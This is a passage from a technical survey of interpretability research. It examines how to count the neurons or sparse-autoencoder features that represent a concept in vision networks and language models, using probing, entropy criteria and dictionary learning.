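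Their results also help explain why networks trained without labels have so few object detectors. Combining filters improved performance by a factor of 5 to 6 in those networks, compared with 2 to 4 in networks trained with labels. The networks trained without labels seem to represent the concepts too, but across more neurons, so counting individual detectors misses them.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

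The networks described so far are all convolutional, so a neuron in an early layer receives input from only a small part of the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and exchanges information among all of them from the first layer on, so in principle it could have object neurons even in that layer.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, counted concepts in four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. One was trained on labelled images, CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and MAE were trained on unlabelled images.

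They used CLIP-Dissect, which needs no labelled pictures. It uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images. It then labels each neuron with the word that best fits the images that activate it most strongly, compared with images in general. The method therefore relies on CLIP's scores even when CLIP is one of the networks under study, and it shares the weakness of all measures based only on a neuron's strongest responses.

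Early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts, and late layers had around twice as many. Colours were the main category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, while objects, animals and plants became dominant. The order is much the same as in AlexNet, although nothing in the design of a transformer forces it. The training task also mattered. In CLIP, about a quarter of the labelled neurons in late layers had activity labels such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

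The number of neurons per concept, however, fell in later layers. In the first layer of the network trained on labelled images, 19 neurons had the label "green", and several other concepts had 10 to 20 neurons each. In later layers, most concepts had only one or two. Since each layer had about 320 labelled neurons, the average fell from more than three per concept to about 1.6. AlexNet may follow the same trend. Its first layer has 36 colour neurons, an average of at least three per colour if their labels come from Broden's 11 colour names, and its last convolutional layer has about two detectors per object.

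These counts can't show whether transformers have more or fewer interpretable neurons than convolutional networks. Dorszewski and colleagues kept the neurons that matched their word better than average for the layer. This rule keeps a little under half of almost any layer, and in all four transformers it kept an average of between 309 and 331 neurons per layer. They chose it to make layers comparable, which works for the variety of concepts, but the rule largely determines how many neurons are labelled.

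Dogs again have the most neurons in a recent count for a convolutional network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports 146 dog neurons in the last layer of a ResNet50, followed by 34 for insects, 32 for food and 31 for birds. Each of these broad categories combines more specific labels. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds, so there could be roughly one neuron per breed, or all 146 could respond to every dog. The number of neurons per concept would be very different in these two cases.

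Network Dissection also works on transformers with a small change. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) places each patch's activation back at the patch's position in the picture, which gives a map to compare with labelled pixels. The same paper shows that CLIP-Dissect's labels can be unstable. As the number of images varied from 100 to 50,000, one neuron's label switched between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles", and another's between "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage". Some of these labels are near-synonyms, but each switch still moves a neuron from one concept's count to another's. A count based on such labels should be repeated with different samples of images, and neurons whose labels keep changing should not count towards any one concept.

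## Counting neurons per concept in language models

A language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and people have labelled text less thoroughly than photographs. Researchers therefore rarely follow Network Dissection in scoring every neuron against a long list of concepts. They usually pick one concept, collect text with and without it, and look for neurons whose activations distinguish the two.

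### Neurons that read tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. In this section, "neurons" means MLP neurons. Their inputs are numbers that represent the current token and the information attention has added from earlier tokens. A neuron therefore has one activation per token, much as a filter has one per position in an image.

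A concept in text can apply to one token ("noun"), two tokens ("social security") or a whole document ("written in French"). For long concepts, experimenters often average a neuron's activations over the text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that averaging makes a neuron for French nouns hard to distinguish from a neuron for French, since both have a higher average in French documents.

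Many recent models, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, have gated MLPs. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$, and its activation is

$$a = \sigma(g) \times u$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is close to zero when $g$ is well below zero and close to $g$ when it is large. The activation is usually large only when the gate $g$ is clearly positive, and its sign is then the sign of $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common. The two signs respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input, and they push the layer's output in opposite directions.

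One gated neuron can thus act as two detectors, perhaps for French when its activation is positive and for computer code when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each sign separately, so a layer of 10,240 neurons has 20,480 possible detectors. Counting only high activations would miss the code detector.

### How sparse probing works

A sparse probe is a classifier that predicts a concept from at most $k$ neurons. In outline:

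1. Collect examples with and without the concept, and record the activations of every neuron in a layer.
2. Rank the neurons, for instance by the difference between their mean activations in the two groups.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the best $k$ neurons. It gives each one a weight, adds up the weighted activations and applies a cutoff.
4. Score the classifier on examples it has not seen.
5. Repeat for other values of $k$, and plot the score against $k$.

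The five best individual neurons may not form the best group of five, because they may all carry the same information. There are too many possible groups to check one by one, so Gurnee and colleagues used two shortcuts. One starts with many neurons and repeatedly retrains the classifier on those with the largest weights. The other is an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best group, but only for small $k$ and among neurons that pass an initial filter.

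The neurons a probe selects depend as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Suppose an experimenter wants to find neurons that respond to politicians. If the examples without politicians are random words, the probe may select a neuron that responds to any person's name. If they are all names of people who are not politicians, it may select a neuron that responds to politics in general, including the names of parties.

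### Why the smallest sufficient k is not a count

It is tempting to interpret the smallest $k$ that gives a good score as the number of neurons for the concept. Two invented concepts show why this fails. The first has 50 neurons that are near-copies of each other, and each separates the concept almost perfectly. The second has no such neuron. Five neurons all fire whenever it is present, but each also fires for 30% of other inputs, independently of the rest. A probe can require all of the neurons it uses to fire, so its false-alarm rate with $k$ of these neurons is $0.3^k$. If a fifth of the examples have the concept, the F1 scores are:

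| Neurons in the probe | 50 near-copies | Five vague neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Smallest $k$ with an F1 of at least 0.99 | 1 | 5 |
| Neurons with an informedness above 0.8 | 50 | 0 |

The concept with 50 selective neurons has the smaller $k$. The filter counts of Agrawal and colleagues have the same limitation.

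Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsest classifier can leave out important neurons that are redundant. To find them all, they recommend repeatedly removing the chosen neurons and probing again. With the 50 near-copies, the score would stay at 0.99 for 50 rounds of probing with $k = 1$ and then drop.

A high $k$ is also ambiguous. The five vague neurons could each help represent many unrelated things, as in superposition. But a classifier for athletes might also need five neurons because the layer has one for each of five sports, and then only one would fire for a typical athlete. Or the concept might be a combination, such as a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Checking which neurons fire together can identify the case of separate sports, but it can't distinguish a combination from superposition,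 because the neurons fire together in both.

### What probing found in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes on seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (trained weights) and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They tested over 100 concepts in ten categories, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people. The largest model was far smaller than the leading models of 2023, so the results are best seen as an early survey.

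In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that responded to 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They compared text containing each phrase with text containing only one of its two words. For every phrase, many individual neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations would not have shown this. In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the neuron also responded to "prime factors" and much else.

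Several such neurons together can still identify a phrase. In one layer, three neurons each fired for "social security" and for many other things, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This is a real case similar to the five vague neurons, with $k = 3$.

For these phrases, one to five neurons usually had notably higher F1 scores than the rest, but all of the top 50 in a layer scored high. As with the image networks, individual neurons also did better than random mixtures of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may use many more neurons than the minimum a classifier needs, because additional neurons widen the gap between the right phrase and similar ones. The classifier's error fell steadily as $k$ increased, then leveled off. The $k$ at which it levels off might indicate how many neurons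 the model uses, though this count would miss neurons that exactly duplicate others, because adding them doesn't reduce the error.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to one type of text. One fired for French, another for code in the programming language Go, and a third for American patents. The Go neuron fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Even these neurons were not perfectly selective. The French neuron also fired on French names in texts in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire on comments. Gurnee and colleagues stress that ruling out every rare exception would mean searching billions of tokens.

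They did not find a comparable pattern for late layers. They discussed the hypothesis that neurons there convert concepts back into tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower" into the four tokens that spell it, but did not test it with probes.

Probes needed fewer neurons on average to reach the same score in larger models, but this depended on the concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly did. For some very simple properties of the text, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each of those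 neurons is more specific.

Some concepts needed a large share of a layer. A probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, at which point it reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that these neurons represent falsehood. They think the probe detected a general pattern of confusion at unexpected words.

The choice of comparison examples can inflate a neuron's score. One neuron in the largest model had an F1 above 0.95 for scientific paper titles when the other examples were randomly chosen tokens. In full papers, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Headings are so rare that a random sample of tokens contains hardly any.

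### Language-specific neurons

Languages are among the few concepts for which researchers have tried to count all the selective neurons in a large model. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several models and recorded $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ for which a neuron was active. They then divided these shares by their total and calculated the entropy:

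$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k \qquad \text{where } p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Entropy is low if one or two languages account for most of the activity and high if the activity is spread evenly. With seven languages, four invented neurons would score as follows:

| When the neuron is active | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 60% of French tokens, 2% of tokens in each other language | 0.75 |
| 60% of French and of Spanish tokens, 2% in each other language | 1.03 |
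| 60% of tokens in every language | 1.95 |
| 0.02% of French tokens, never in other languages | 0 |

The last neuron has the lowest possible entropy, but it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore also set a minimum activity level. In Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to be active for more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language. Among the neurons that met this requirement, they selected those with the lowest entropy, which made up 1% of all neurons in the model.

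This gave about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. Like other methods that select neurons by rank, this one fixes the total in advance, here at 1% of the model's 2.29 million neurons. How the selected neurons are divided among languages and layers is more informative. The table gives the counts for LLaMA-2 70B and for BLOOM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. (The BLOOM figures add up the counts that Tang and colleagues list for each layer.)

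| Language | LLaMA-2 70B | BLOOM 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 445 |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 653 |
| French | 6,082 | 680 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 551 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 2,823 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | not tested |

The LLaMA-2 column adds up to 34,527, so each selected neuron counts towards 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters the two languages have in common.

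English has the fewest language-specific neurons in both models, even though it makes up almost 90% of LLaMA-2's training text. Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The low count may also result partly from how language-specific neurons are defined. If the model uses the same neurons for English and for the meaning of texts in other languages, those neurons are active in every language and the entropy criterion excludes them. English might then use more neurons overall than any other language, even though the fewest are specific to it.

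Tang and colleagues conclude that language-specific neurons are mainly in the bottom and top layers. This is true of the 80-layer LLaMA-2 70B. Its second layer has almost 7,000 of these neurons, counting those shared by several languages once for each language. Layers 5 to 47 have roughly 100 each, and the last four layers have over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers convert different languages into a shared form and the last ones convert it back into words. BLOOM does not fit this pattern, because its first nine layers have only five language-specific neurons in total. Almost 90% of its language-specific neurons are in the last five of its 30 layers.

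French is also a real example of the difference between $k$ and a count. In the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues could identify French text from a single neuron, so $k = 1$. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which is about as large as the biggest Pythia model, 1,022 neurons count as French neurons under the entropy criterion. The models and criteria differ, but the two numbers don't contradict each other.

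### What the entropy criterion leaves open

Later studies have used the same entropy criterion with different settings. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) selects between 1% and 5% of neurons, a range that can raise the total about fivefold for the same model. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares the entropy criterion with a looser rule that accepts any neuron whose activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in a language. The looser rule selects more neurons, many of which belong to several languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the entropy criterion also allows sharing, so a "specific" neuron may serve more than one language.

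It is also unclear whether these neurons respond to a language or to its writing system. In a set of seven languages where only Chinese is written entirely in Chinese characters, a neuron that responds to those characters would look like a neuron for Chinese. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies the criterion to both neurons and dictionary features, and concludes that models encode script more than linguistic structure. An experimenter could check individual neurons by showing the model the same sentences in two scripts.

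The list of languages affects the result too. If Portuguese were added, many Spanish neurons would probably respond to it, and their entropy would rise. The criterion also requires a neuron to be active for about half of the tokens in a language, so it misses narrower neurons, such as one that responds only to French verbs.

Gated neurons also complicate the count. Tang and colleagues count a neuron in LLaMA-2 as active whenever its gate is positive, regardless of $u$. A neuron with large positive activations for French and large negative ones for Vietnamese would therefore count as one neuron shared by both languages, whereas counting each sign separately would make it two detectors, one for each language. A neuron with a positive gate and $u$ close to zero also counts as active, although it contributes almost nothing to the layer's output.

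### Neurons that recur across training runs

A count from one model might depend on the random weights it started with. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with different starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons from different models. Between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other models consistently activated on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation and belonged to one of a few families.

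*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them were still universal later in training.

A figure of 1% to 5% does not mean that the models share only 1% to 5% of their concepts. Suppose a neuron in each of two models fires for every French legal term, and these make up 1% of tokens. Each neuron also fires for another 1% of tokens, but those are chemical names in one model and sports results in the other. The correlation between the neurons is

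$$\frac{0.01 - 0.02^2}{0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 0.49$$

even though both detect every French legal term. A strict threshold would reject the match. Polysemantic neurons are therefore less likely to count as universal, unless two models happen to combine the same concepts.

Universality also measures whether individual neurons have close matches in other models, not whether models devote similar numbers of neurons to a concept. Two models could each have 20 neurons for a concept without any close matches between them. AlexNets trained from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. To check whether "French" reliably gets more neurons than "German", an experimenter should repeat the whole count on several training runs.

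### Probing newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied sparse probing to newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They compared neurons with dictionary features, which are the units of a second network trained to represent a layer's activity with only a few units active at a time. Many researchers consider these features easier to interpret than neurons.

The first test used 113 tasks on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity, code and factual knowledge. For each task, the researchers ranked neurons by the difference in mean activation between the task's two classes, treating positive and negative differences separately. They then trained probes on up to 32 of these neurons and scored them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

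With a single neuron, the average AUC was between 0.837 and 0.883, depending on the model. With a single dictionary feature it was between 0.785 and 0.849. Neurons had the higher average in all nine comparisons and at every $k$. With $k = 1$, they won between 70 and 87 of the 113 tasks, and dictionary features between 6 and 18. (Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which makes all of these averages slightly too high, but they did this for both methods.)

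Additional neurons helped only moderately. In Llama 3.1 8B, using 16 neurons instead of one raised the average AUC from 0.883 to 0.925. One neuron therefore provides much of the information that a linear probe can find, though the experiment doesn't show how many other neurons would have done nearly as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that a chosen neuron may only correlate with the concept in the test examples and represent something else when it is most active.

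### 1,500 word pairs

Dictionary features did better at detecting word pairs, so Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger test on word pairs. In a billion tokens of web text, they found 11,614 pairs that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough comparison examples. They kept the 1,500 whose words appear together most often relative to how common each word is. For each pair, the test had 1,600 examples with both words, 800 with only the first and 800 with only the second.

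They trained probes on each of the first six layers. They then took the best single neuron for each pair and found the text that activated it most strongly. If that text contained the pair, the neuron counted as a match. The ranges in the table are across layers:

| | AUC with one unit | AUC with eight units | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.982–0.991 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.6% |
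| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in experts | 0.873–0.957 | 0.957–0.997 | 20.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, dictionary features | 0.964–0.988 | 0.988–0.996 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, dictionary features | 0.977–0.992 | 0.996–0.999 | 21.7% |

Eight neurons in Gemma 3 4B can detect a typical pair almost perfectly, compared with about nine in Qwen 3 4B. In Gemma, the best neuron for each of the 1,500 pairs responded most strongly to something other than the pair itself.

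The match test is quite strict because it considers only one text per neuron. A neuron could respond strongly to "social security" and fail because one other phrase activated it slightly more. The test also checks only the neuron that the probe selects, but the probe would normally select a neuron that fired for a pair and nothing else, since its AUC would be close to 1. The average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons in Gemma 3 4B suggests that few pairs have such a neuron.

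### How a good probe can lack a dedicated neuron

The probe only has to distinguish examples that contain a word pair from the other examples in its data set. Half of the examples contain the pair, but the pair is very rare in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires for 95% of the examples with "social security", for 5% of those with only one of the two words, and for 1% of all tokens in ordinary text. In the data set, 95% of its firings are correct, and its AUC is 0.95. If the phrase appears three times per million tokens, the minimum frequency for the 1,500 pairs, then a million tokens of ordinary text produce about 3 correct firings and 10,000 others, so only about one firing in 3,500 is for "social security".

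Like the Monarch neuron in AlexNet, this neuron would pass a threshold on informedness but fail one on precision. It would also almost certainly fail the match test.

Eight neurons of this kind, like the five vague neurons, can identify the phrase together if the other things they respond to differ. A layer can therefore represent far more word pairs than it has neurons. The study's 11,614 pairs already outnumber the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, and the sample of web text contained almost 31 million different pairs. Sharing neurons between word pairs causes little confusion because a token can complete only one pair at a time.

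Even among dictionaries, a high AUC does not guarantee a match. A second dictionary for Qwen 3 4B, trained with a different method, had an AUC similar to that of the dictionary in the table but matched only 2.6% of pairs.

### More neurons per layer

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, with 704 neurons each, and a router sends each token to eight of these experts. The best neuron in the experts matched 20.1% of the pairs, or about 300, close to the result for the Qwen dictionary in the table. The model's other neurons, presumably those in the part of each layer that processes every token, matched 0.9%.

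Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that mixture-of-experts models can represent finer concepts because they have so many neurons. The experts in one layer have 90,112 neurons in total, almost nine times as many as a layer of Gemma 3 4B. The router may also help. If it sends legal text to one group of experts and recipes to another, a neuron in the first group cannot respond to recipes, even if its weights would otherwise make it do so. However, this is only one model, and it differs from the others in size and training as well as design.

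In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers counting neurons per concept have to decide how to treat tokens that never reach a neuron's expert. A neuron may be inactive for a phrase because the phrase doesn't match its weights or because the router sent the token to a different expert. Researchers can record zero in both cases if they want to describe what the whole model does with the phrase. To describe what the neuron itself responds to, they can include only tokens that reached its expert.

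### Recent counts for single tasks

In a 2026 study cited by Shabalin and Piotrowski, Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer (0.2% of the layer). They looked for neurons that contribute to the answer, not just neurons whose activations predict a label.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In one layer they found no neuron dedicated to the colour, but three polysemantic neurons were active. The count for "red" in this layer on that prompt would be three if it included every neuron that contributes to the concept, and zero if it included only neurons that respond to nothing else.

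## Counting learned features instead of neurons

The count for "red" in Gemma 3 4B was either three or zero, depending on whether it included polysemantic neurons. Many researchers avoid this ambiguity by counting the features of a dictionary, a second network that usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. They hope that each feature will respond to one concept.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries for a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so it was hard to say whether to count it as a Korean neuron.

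Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons would each respond to a single concept, by allowing very few neurons, or even just one, to be active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, are each followed by their own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token) is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training reduces the loss, so it produces the neuron that fires for two concepts. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and trained a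 dictionary afterwards.

### How to train a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder copies its input to its output through a wide layer with few active units. The input is a list $x$ of the layer's activations for one token. The activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i = \max\big(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder, the direction in activation space that it detects, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants set by training. Each feature also has a decoder $d_i$, the direction it adds to the output, and the output is

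$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Many newer dictionaries limit activity in other ways. A TopK dictionary keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token, and a JumpReLU dictionary sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

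Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, or up to 256 per neuron, on 8 billion activation vectors. Some features stopped firing during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match inputs that the dictionary reconstructed badly.

A transcoder has the same structure, but it reconstructs an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons instead of describing their activity. Like a neuron, each feature detects one direction in the input and adds another direction to the output.

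### What "features per concept" means

Dictionary features can replace neurons as the rows of the grid in the first section. The selectivity measures and the relation $C \times n = N \times c$ work the same way. But the experimenter now chooses the number of rows, $N$, and could train dictionaries of 4,000 and 4 million features on the same layer.

This choice would matter less if every layer had a definite set of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly assumes such a set. It treats each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few unknown "ground truth" features and looks for a dictionary with a match for each feature. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

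*Towards Monosemanticity: Decomposing Language Models With Dictionary Learning* reports that dictionaries trained on different language models had mostly similar features, which suggests that the features are more than an accident of one model. But features also split as the dictionary grew. One feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, became three features with subtler roles.

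Splitting can move a count in either direction. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature that fires for 90% of French tokens and nothing else. In a larger dictionary, 20 features divide the same tokens equally among themselves, perhaps by subject:

| | One broad feature | 20 narrow features |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each feature | 90% | 4.5% |
| Precision of each feature | 100% | 100% |
| Features with a precision above 0.9 | 1 | 20 |
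| Features with an informedness above 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The two dictionaries carry the same information about whether a text is French, and the model hasn't changed at all.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific feature fires instead. Penalising activity encourages this. Suppose a layer represents any mention of a dog by a direction $d$, and a mention of a poodle by $d + p$, where $d$ and $p$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A dictionary could have one feature for $d$ and one for $p$. Both would fire for poodles with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. Alternatively, the second feature could point along $d + p$ and fire only for poodles, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the dog feature does not fire for them. Both versions reconstruct every mention perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty. In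 a TopK dictionary, it also leaves room for another feature to fire.

The remaining "dog" feature now responds to dogs other than poodles. If poodles make up a tenth of all mentions of dogs, the feature's recall for dogs is at most 90%, and every other breed with its own feature lowers that recall further. Its strongest activations would still all be on mentions of dogs, so someone who looked only at those would not notice that it misses some breeds.

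Splitting and absorption are not inevitable. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither appeared in their transcoders by default, though some changes to training could cause them. They did find isolated cases of splitting, such as two features that both matched the positive side of one neuron. A count of features per concept should therefore include results from several dictionary sizes and thresholds.

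### Common concepts and missing ones

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. A summary of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, lists dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all trained on the model's middle layer.

Even dictionaries of this size leave concepts out. Templeton and colleagues found that the more often a concept appears in the dictionary's training text, the more likely it is to have its own feature. A reader's notes on the paper, *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, put coverage at roughly 60%. That figure must refer to some chosen set of concepts, since nobody has a complete list of what a model represents.

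Frequency matters because the training objective averages reconstruction error over tokens. If two features improve reconstruction equally on the tokens where their concepts appear, but one concept appears in one token per thousand and the other in one per million, the first feature reduces the average error a thousand times as much. A dictionary with a limited number of features will therefore tend to omit the rarer concept.

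Finding no features for a concept is thus weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. The dictionary may also be trained on different text from the model. If that text contains little legal writing, legal concepts may have few features even if the model represents many of them. Neuron counts don't have this problem, because the neurons don't depend on the text the experimenter chooses.

A feature's name also may not describe most of what activates it. The best-known feature from Claude 3 Sonnet is named for the Golden Gate Bridge, but a forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the name comes from the feature's strongest activations and that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. The Monarch neuron in AlexNet had much the same problem.

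### Language-specific features and neurons

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* adapts the entropy criterion of Tang and colleagues to count dictionary features in Llama 3.2 1B. Each of the model's 16 layers had a dictionary of 131,072 features, and the test texts covered 15 languages. The criterion needed new thresholds because features are rarely active. Tang and colleagues set the minimum activity level at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which for neurons in LLaMA-2 70B meant being active on about half of all tokens. For the dictionary features, the same percentile was an activation rate of 0.07%, which would have excluded almost nothing.

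The study kept features that were active for more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. It assigned each feature to every language in which the feature was active at least half as often as in its top language. A feature assigned to only one language counted as language-specific.

This left 540 language-specific features out of about 2.1 million, or 0.03%. Another 503 features belonged to two or more languages. The language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

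The study also selected language-specific neurons by taking the 1% with the lowest entropy, which is about 1,300 of the 131,072 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B. This count depends on the 1% rule, just as the number of features depends on the thresholds, so the lower feature count is not evidence that the model uses fewer features than neurons for languages.

All five languages in the text used to train the dictionaries had fewer specific features than the other ten. English made up 74% of that text, and German, French, Spanish and Italian made up the rest. The study suggests that English features may be too narrow to meet its activity requirements, as are the 20 French features in the table above. A common concept is more likely to have at least one feature, but it may have fewer that pass a criterion based on recall.

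Some of the features that passed also respond to other languages. One classed as specific to Japanese is strongly active for parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish one also detects verb endings in Romance languages. A feature can fire regularly in only one language but most strongly in another.

The study compared features and neurons by using each to identify the language of new texts. It counted how many of each language's features were active and chose the language with the highest count. In Llama 3.2 1B, this worked almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task, while neurons did poorly. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons did roughly as well as features. Suppressing features affected the intended language more selectively than suppressing neurons did.

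These results don't show that features are better units than neurons, because the selection rules differed too. The feature rule accepted only features specific to a single language, whereas a neuron active in both Spanish and Portuguese could count toward both languages' totals. A fairer comparison would apply the single-language rule to both features and neurons, and adjust the activity thresholds so that each language had the same number of units of each kind.

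### Counts in "GPT and Prejudice"

A small experiment with novels gives concept counts for a whole model. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained an eight-layer language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. They then wrote 665 short prompts, such as "The girl" and "His wife", and labelled them with 11 concepts, including marriage, wealth and duty.

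The paper reports how many "neurons" in each layer were selective for these concepts, but its neurons are units of sparse autoencoders, not of the language model. A unit had to exceed an activation of 5.0 and fire for between 5 and 150 prompts. It also had to fire more often for prompts with some concept than for prompts without it. Mahran and Simbeck then assigned it to the concept with the highest average precision. The shares in the table come from dividing their counts by the size of each dictionary:

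| Layer | Dictionary features | Selective features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,688 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2,688 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3,584 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3,584 | 34 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 3,584 | 62 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 4,480 | 105 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 4,480 | 147 | 3.3% |
| 8 | 4,480 | 142 | 3.2% |

Mahran and Simbeck interpret the rise as a greater density of features in later layers. They used larger dictionaries for those layers because they expected them to be more complex, and this accounts for part of the rise. Dividing by dictionary size reduces the increase between layers 1 and 7 from 37-fold to 22-fold.

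The fixed cutoff of 5.0 may explain much of what remains. The model's activations grow with depth and appear to be four to five times as large in layer 8 as in layer 1, judging from the reconstruction errors and cosine similarities that Mahran and Simbeck report. As a result, dictionary features probably also have larger activations in later layers, so more of them would pass the cutoff even if they were no more selective. A separate cutoff for each layer, such as a fixed percentile of its activations, would remove this effect.

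Almost any unit that fires for a few prompts will fire more often with at least one of the 11 concepts than without it, so this requirement excludes very little. The mean average precision in each layer was only 0.22 to 0.27. By chance, average precision is roughly the share of prompts that have the concept. That share must average at least 9% across the 11 concepts when every prompt has one or more of them, and choosing the best of 11 scores for each unit raises the chance level further. Many of the 523 selective features may therefore be weakly related to their concepts or unrelated, and repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how many.

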